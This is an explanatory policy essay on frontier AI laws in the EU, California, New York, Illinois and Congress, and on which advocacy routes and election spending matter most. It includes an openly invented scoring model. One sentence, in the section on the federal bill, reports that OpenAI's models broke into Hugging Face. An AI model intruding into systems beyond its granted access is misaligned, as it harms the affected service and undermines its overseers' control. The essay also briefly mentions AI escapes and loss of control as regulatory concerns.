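Siegmann and Anderljung thought EU rules were unlikely to reach US federal law directly. They considered a route through California more plausible, because companies subject to state laws might ask Congress for a matching national one. There is now evidence for the second step, from state to federal law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and asked for a similar federal law. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois Act, calling it one of the strongest frontier safety laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A lab that already follows a rule loses little when another government adopts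 it, and may gain if the new law binds a competitor that does less. The evidence for the first step, from EU rules to California law, is much weaker.

Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws a de facto national compliance standard. The description is fair, but the second and third laws did little to create it, because the leading labs were already subject to SB 53 and had no reason to write a weaker framework for other states.

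A copied law can also have little effect. Siegmann and Anderljung cite the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, which more than a dozen countries imitated even though it had not led to significant litigation in the EU.

### When compliance with one law counts under another

A lab under several laws would prefer to file one report. SB 53 makes this possible, but only for incident reporting. *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (Fisher Phillips, 2025) notes that California's Office of Emergency Services may recognise equivalent federal standards. The office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as SB 53. A lab may then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and California treats the lab as compliant for as long as it does so.

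If the lab breaks the federal rule, it also breaks SB 53, so California can still sue. This is the main difference from preemption, which would take away the state's power to enforce its law. But the federal rule does not have to require a report to California, so the state could end up with less information than it has now.

Illinois has a broader clause. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state's emergency agency must identify any federal rules that are substantially equivalent or stricter on incident reporting, catastrophic risk mitigation or outside audits. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act without its preemption section, a lab might satisfy much of the Illinois Act by complying with the federal one.

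In early December 2026 these clauses had little practical use, because no federal statute imposed such duties. They also do not cover European law. A separate Illinois bill, unlike SB 315, would let a developer with a substantially similar safety protocol meet one of its requirements by agreeing to be bound by the safety rules in the EU Code. That would give a voluntary European document legal effect in an American state.

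The AI Act has no matching clause for American law. A lab can show the Commission its SB 53 framework as evidence of compliance, but the Commission decides whether the lab's measures satisfy Article 55.

### Did the laws copy the labs?

The laws may match what labs do because legislators wrote existing lab practice into them. The dates support this explanation. METR proposed the idea of a responsible scaling policy, and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, before SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks and calls the frameworks a foundation for all three laws. Anthropic also claims that its policy influenced the laws, though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

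The overlap in content between the Code and labs' own practices supports the same conclusion. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares labs' existing practices with the Code's safety measures, and CSIS reports that it found a great deal of alignment. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, draws first on the Code and then on common elements of companies' own policies, which would be hard to combine in one text if they differed greatly.

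Further evidence is that legislators dropped most of the more demanding proposals, including compulsory audits in California and New York, and kept mainly the duties that labs already accepted.

But this explanation does not account for the new duties to tell a regulator about stolen weights within five days, send California summaries of risks from internal use, and pay for a yearly audit in Illinois. It also does not explain why two labs added manipulation to their frameworks after the EU Code required it. The laws took the requirements they share from industry practice, and the labs then changed their documents where a law went further.

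### What a second law adds

If a new law repeats what a lab already does under another, the lab will probably change very little. The new law can still be valuable as insurance in case the lab changes its voluntary commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy. The earlier version committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new one separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

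SB 53 would not have prevented that change, because it lets a company loosen even the framework it is legally required to have. As Anthropic wrote, the law stops labs from quietly abandoning their commitments. Article 55 gives stronger protection, because its duty to mitigate systemic risk does not depend on a lab's policy or on what competitors do.

Putting the same duty in two laws gives more protection when different events threaten each law. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that Congress will displace state frontier laws within five years. One federal act could displace California's, New York's and Illinois's together, so having three state laws instead of one doesn't reduce that risk. If a similar EU duty has an independent 10 per cent chance of repeal, the chance of losing both is 3 per cent. The true figure would be higher, because the same American administration is pressing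 both the states and the EU. The EU duty would also not cover models that a lab never offers in Europe.

Repeating a duty in a second jurisdiction also gives a second authority the right to act. If the Commission avoids a case for fear of tariffs, California's attorney general can still bring one. After the July break-in, the Commission and California each asked OpenAI for documents without having to wait for the other.

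A law changes conduct more when it contains a duty that no other law imposes. As of early December 2026, these were the main ones for the leading labs:

| Duty found in one place | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigate severe risks adequately, whatever the lab's own framework promises | EU AI Act | In force |
| Give officials access to a model for evaluation when they demand it | EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 |
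| Assess the risk of harmful manipulation | EU Code | Applies to signatories |
| Report stolen model weights before anyone is hurt | EU Code | Applies to signatories |
| Commission a yearly outside audit of compliance with the lab's own framework | Illinois | Starts in 2028 |
| Follow further safety-reporting rules written by a state regulator | New York | The power starts in January 2027 |

California is missing from the table, although its law, SB 53, had the most influence on the others. From January 2027, New York will require a published framework and Illinois will protect safety staff who raise concerns, so almost every duty in SB 53 will also apply in at least one of those states. Repealing SB 53 would then change little for labs that operate in all three states, unless Congress had also overridden the other two laws.

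## Where would extra advocacy make the most difference?

A new law adds little if it repeats duties that labs already have elsewhere, and its value ends if another government displaces it. Advocates choosing a route must also consider how likely their work is to change the law at all. A rough way to combine these considerations is to multiply five estimates:

Value of an effort = change in the chance of a duty × share of leading labs covered × enforcement strength × expected years in force × share of the duty not already required elsewhere

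Enforcement strength ranges from 0, for a duty labs can ignore, to 1, for a duty they must always obey. The last estimate is low for a state law that copies SB 53 and high for a duty that no other law contains.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a small group can spend a year on either a state bill or a federal bill. Every number in the table is invented.

| | State effort | State effort if the law lasts five years | Federal effort |
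|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the chance of a duty | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Share of leading labs covered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Enforcement strength | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Expected years in force | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Share not required elsewhere | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Value | 0.0081 | 0.0203 | 0.0168 |

The group is ten times as likely to bring about the state law as the federal one, but the federal effort is still worth about twice as much, because a federal duty would be stronger, last longer and repeat less of what labs already have to do. This assumes the state law lasts two years. The two efforts would be worth the same if it lasted a little over four years, and the state effort would be worth more if it lasted longer. The choice therefore depends mainly on when Congress might displace state law, which a group working in one state can hardly influence.

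Small errors in these estimates can also change the ranking. If the group would raise the state bill's chances by 11 percentage points instead of five, the state effort would come out ahead even if the law lasted only two years. Nobody can estimate such a change that precisely, so the model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for ranking the routes.

### What the model leaves out

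The model does not include harm to other laws. Suppose the federal act also displaced state duties without replacing them, and that those duties covered 0.9 of the labs at a strength of 0.3, had five years left, and were 60 per cent not duplicated by other laws. They would be worth 0.81. A 0.005 increase in the chance of losing them would reduce the expected value by about 0.004, roughly a quarter of the federal effort's value. By the same arithmetic, stopping a sweeping preemption bill can be worth about as much as some attempts to pass a new law.

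It also leaves out the effect of states copying each other's laws. If SB 53 had defined a reportable incident better, the laws that New York and Illinois based on it might have been better too.

The model treats all duties as equally useful, although a power to stop a dangerous AI system could prevent far more harm than a duty to publish a document. It also treats the five estimates as independent, but stricter duties tend to be less durable.

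Finally, the model omits work on existing laws. Suppose a few skilled evaluators raised the strength of EU enforcement from 0.40 to 0.41 for five years, across all the leading labs, and half of the duties existed nowhere else. Their work would be worth 0.01 × 1 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.025, more than any result in the table. These numbers are invented too, but a small improvement in enforcement can be worth as much as a new statute because it doesn't require winning a vote first.

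### How advocates have changed texts

California's SB 1047 is the clearest case of a defeated bill that still had an effect. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Economic Security California Action and the youth-led group Encode sponsored it in 2024. Both chambers passed it despite opposition from OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. That summer, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, gave Anthropic much of what it had asked for. He dropped a planned state agency, limited lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care. OpenAI still opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it.

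When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced the expert group whose report became the basis for SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, this time with the Secure AI Project. SB 53 probably would not exist without the failed campaign for SB 1047, since Newsom would otherwise have had little reason to commission the report. But what the labs would accept shaped the content of SB 53 more than the campaign did.

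In New York, Governor Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act with a text close to California's SB 53. More than 150 parents asked her to sign the original. Its sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, lost the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and the maximum penalties fell by 90%, but they secured a 72-hour reporting deadline and an office that can write rules. The fairest comparison for the final Act is a plain copy of SB 53, and against that the sponsors gained a good deal.

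The compulsory audit in Illinois is harder to attribute to advocates, because OpenAI endorsed the Illinois Act and a duty that a leading lab supports needs less outside help to pass. Still, Illinois legislators kept the audit after California and New York had dropped theirs, so a proposal that fails in two states can pass in a third.

Civil society groups were among the nearly 1,000 people and organisations that formally took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice, mostly by commenting on three drafts. The AI companies also had separate workshops with the chairs. Reporters Without Borders left the process in 2025, complaining that the draft did too little to protect access to reliable information. Rights groups also failed to get threats to fundamental rights onto the list of risks that every signatory must assess in full. Concerns about catastrophe fared better, and loss of control is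 on that list, probably in part because researchers who shared those concerns, including Yoshua Bengio, were among the experts writing the text. Being one of the drafters probably gave people more influence than submitting hundreds of written comments would have.

#### The federal bill

The best-documented change came between the Great American AI Act draft of 4 June and the FRONTIER Act of 23 July. According to the press release in Capitol Releases, seven weeks of stakeholder feedback led the sponsors to narrow the bill's preemption of state law and sharpen its rules on audits and reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said in a later release that the narrower preemption clause answered the main concern of Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, which then backed the bill. In a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited researchers,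 experts and civil society with helping to produce a better bill.

The timing supports the politicians who credited outside groups with influencing the bill. Critics attacked one clause, the sponsors changed it within weeks, and at least one critic changed sides. The politicians' thanks alone would be weaker evidence, because politicians like to thank outside groups to make a bill look widely supported.

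Advocates did not get everything they wanted in the July bill. It dropped the draft's whistleblower section, which Bullock had considered too weak, and it does not mention CAISI. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which currently receives $15 million, according to an FAQ from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). An authorisation only permits Congress to provide money, so CAISI lost its best claim to more funding rather than any actual funds.

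After July, advocacy groups and one of the bill's co-sponsors pressed for further changes, and the 19 November summary of the revised bill appeared to leave more room for stricter state laws. But by then OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and Democrats had won both chambers, so it is impossible to say how much of the change came from advocacy.

These cases probably overstate how much advocacy achieves on average, since few people study bills that die in committee. But they suggest that advocates can change wording more easily than win votes, especially in the few weeks when a sponsor is rewriting a bill and needs allies.

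### Money in the 2026 elections

Super PACs are political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate that spending with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, more than in any earlier cycle. That is over five times CAISI's annual appropriation.

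Two networks with opposite aims dominated the spending:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, $20 million |
| Resources | About $100 million at its launch in August 2025 | $80 million raised by June 2026, by its own account |
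| Largest contest | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who lost | About $15 million for Bores |
| A defeat in November | South Carolina Senate | Alabama's 2nd District |

The donors and campaign figures come mainly from Sataua and from Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First's fundraising total comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). By late June the safety side had spent more than the industry side, nearly $28 million against $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, campaigns against stricter regulation and does not have to name its donors, as Citation Needed notes.

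#### The Bores race

Bores ran in the June Democratic primary for a New York City House seat. Outside spending totaled more than $40 million, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future on the race, but Bores still lost to Micah Lasher.

The public radio station WYSU (2026) reports that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and had co-sponsored the state's AI law. The two networks spent about $23 million on a race between two supporters of that law. Bores knew the subject better and might have written stronger bills, but the two would probably have voted similarly on AI. Public First's share alone matched CAISI's annual funding from Congress.

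The fight may also have drawn more attention to AI as an issue. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores telling The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Public First's Brad Carson made a similar claim in an article on Encode AI's website. In the same article, Adam Kovacevich, who runs a tech industry group, dismissed such talk as spin after an embarrassing loss. Neither Carson nor Kovacevich offered polling that would settle the matter.

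#### Why win rates mislead

An article republished by Rep. Lieu's office after the New York primary reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, with two results still to come. Every candidate Public First had supported in its 11 races had won, except Bores.

Such records are weak evidence of influence, because a group can win by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, tested this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future similarly put most of its general election money into safe seats.

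The AI networks had mixed results in the competitive races. Leading the Future's Republican arm and an allied group spent about $4.8 million on Darline Graham's Senate campaign in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican who lost in Colorado and $960,000 on the primary campaign of an Alabama Republican who lost in November. In a Florida district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First, although Public First had spent three times as much.

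AI money probably had little to do with most of these outcomes. Democrats took both chambers and flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, which would be odd if the networks' spending had decided the races.

Campaign money can still change laws without changing who wins. White attributes much of the crypto groups' power in Congress to lawmakers' fear of becoming their next target. Counts of wins and losses miss any legislator who never introduces an AI bill out of this fear. November's results should have reduced it, but Leading the Future still has just over $20 million. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) found in August that AI groups had also started spending on state elections, so state legislators may face more pressure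 in 2027.

### Lobbying in Brussels and the blocked House floor

European elections offer fewer opportunities for this kind of spending, and companies mostly lobby officials and lawmakers directly. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, found in 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on EU lobbying, a third more than two years earlier. They counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, compared with 720 members of the European Parliament. Only part of this lobbying concerns frontier AI, because the totals also cover issues such as advertising and cloud computing.

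The 2026 omnibus shows the limits of that lobbying, since it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left the duties for frontier models almost unchanged. Lobbyists may find enforcement easier to influence, because a company can privately ask the regulator for more time.

The House schedule was often the obstacle in Washington in 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. On 16 September ten House members, three of them Republicans, asked their leaders to act. They said committees had already approved "dozens of bipartisan bills", according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. That larger number may cover a longer period.

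Winning over an eleventh member would have done little for those bills, because party leaders decide which bills reach the floor. Democrats will control the schedule from January, and seven of the ten members who signed are Democrats. The change in control helps most with bills that already have support from both parties, since Republicans can still block others in the Senate.

Advocates have been better at blocking federal bills than at passing them. Attempts to limit state AI laws failed twice in Congress in 2025 because members of both parties opposed the attempts, according to NOTUS. The obstacles that make a new federal duty unlikely also make it hard for the industry to remove state duties.

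### Which route should come first?

#### The EU

Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast of a Brussels effect is one argument for working on EU law, since a better rule there can also protect people elsewhere. The other is that the AI Act already requires labs to reduce systemic risk, and the Commission can already evaluate AI models and impose fines. Advocates can therefore skip the most uncertain step in the model and concentrate on staff, technical evidence and the standard that will eventually replace the Code.

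The main problem is that the Commission may not want to use its powers because of the threat of American tariffs, which good evidence and more evaluators cannot remove. CSIS also doubts how much Europe has influenced American legislation, which weakens the claim that EU work shapes laws elsewhere. The case for advocacy in the EU is therefore strongest for duties that labs cannot easily confine to Europe, such as better security for their tests.

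#### The states

The Washington Examiner quotes advocate Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who wants the states to "continue to lead on AI protections". Three states have enacted frontier laws and Congress has enacted none, which supports his position. Bullock wants federal legislation but considers state laws much easier to pass.

He also makes the best argument against relying on the states. He thinks that even at its best, the Illinois government has only a small fraction of the capacity for complex interstate regulation that the federal government has at its worst. A fourth state law modelled on SB 53 would not close that gap. State work is worth more if it adds a missing duty, such as reporting an escape that hurts nobody, or helps New York's new office write good rules.

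#### Congress

Bullock argues for building federal capacity early, partly because he thinks AI might create extremely serious national security problems within ten years, and possibly within two. He expects officials to improvise if there is no statute, as they did when they restricted Anthropic's models in June.

Obernolte and Trahan also argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that only a law written by both parties can survive changes in Congress and the White House. That is plausible, because a party that helped write a law has less reason to repeal it.

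But a compromise law that is hard to repeal is also hard to improve, and a weak one could displace stronger state rules. Bullock considered this danger serious enough to judge the June draft harmful overall, even though he called its safety provisions the best yet proposed. He also doubts that the current commerce secretary would prioritize the work, though later officials could use the same powers.

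#### A treaty

Scher and colleagues at MIRI would put an international halt first. If any company in any country could build a superintelligence that killed everyone, Illinois audits and EU fines would at best delay the disaster. Someone who accepts that premise should value the other routes mainly for how they help bring about a halt.

Such a treaty would be hard to secure because neither the US nor the Chinese government is seeking one. In the model, a treaty that was certain to happen would be worth about 17, using invented estimates of full coverage, enforcement of 0.9, 20 years in force and 95 per cent of the duty being new. An advocacy effort would have to raise the chance of a treaty by about 0.1 percentage points to match the federal effort in the table. That could be a reasonable estimate for an adviser to one of the two presidents, but it seems very optimistic for a typical campaign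 group.

The model also leaves out how much harm a duty would prevent, so it understates what MIRI believes is at stake. Someone who thinks only a halt can avert extinction should accept a much smaller chance of achieving one, whereas ordinary national laws can do more to prevent harm for someone who mainly fears accidents and cyberattacks.

### Nationality, skills and time

Where someone can help most depends partly on citizenship, which can rule out political donations and the most useful jobs. American law bars most foreigners from donating to or spending on US elections at any level, though permanent residents may do so. A European donor therefore cannot lawfully support Public First's candidates, but can pay for research that congressional staff read. Staff jobs at the European Commission normally require EU citizenship, and work with classified material at CAISI normally requires US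 citizenship.

British advocates have an unusual opportunity at home because a few undecided ministers could determine whether the UK imposes binding duties on frontier AI developers. A British official could also influence the safeguards the UK proposes to other countries during its G20 presidency in 2027.

Different decisions call for different skills:

| Open decision | When | Who could help most |
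|---|---|---|
| Whether the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic | Possibly December 2026 or January 2027 | Engineers who can explain how the tests failed |
| New York's rules for frontier developers | The power starts in January 2027 | Regulatory lawyers and model evaluators |
| The text of a reintroduced FRONTIER Act | From January 2027 | Legislative drafters and people trusted by both parties |
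| California's yearly review of its definitions | From 2027 | Researchers with evidence about incidents the law misses |
| British powers over frontier labs | Undecided | Constituents, former officials and security experts |
| Standards for auditors in Illinois | Before audits start in 2028 | Auditors and specialists in AI testing |

A skilled evaluator may achieve more by joining an understaffed regulator than by asking it to hire someone. A lawyer can get a definition changed while the sponsor is still rewriting a bill, whereas a large public campaign is better suited to persuading a governor to sign it. American charities are not allowed to support candidates, and a donor who can pay for either another round of election advertising or several years of technical work could consider what spending on the Bores race achieved.

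The choice also depends on when an advocate expects very powerful AI. Suppose the most dangerous period ends in December 2029. If the FRONTIER Act became law in March 2027, its licensed assessments might provide only about a year of protection before that period ends. With one useful year instead of eight, the value of the hypothetical federal effort would fall from 0.0168 to 0.0021. A state law that took effect in January 2028 would still have two useful years and keep its value of 0.0081. Helping the Commission or California's attorney general use existing powers could have an effect sooner than either law.

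If very powerful AI is ten or more years away, efforts that take years to produce results become more attractive. A federal agency could train staff, learn from mistakes and survive a department secretary who opposed its work. Governments would also have time to test the chip monitoring that a treaty would need.

A sudden crisis could shorten these timetables, as Chernobyl did for the convention on nuclear accident notification. An advocate who expects such a crisis has reason to draft a precise, legally sound text now, even for a proposal that has almost no chance of passing today.
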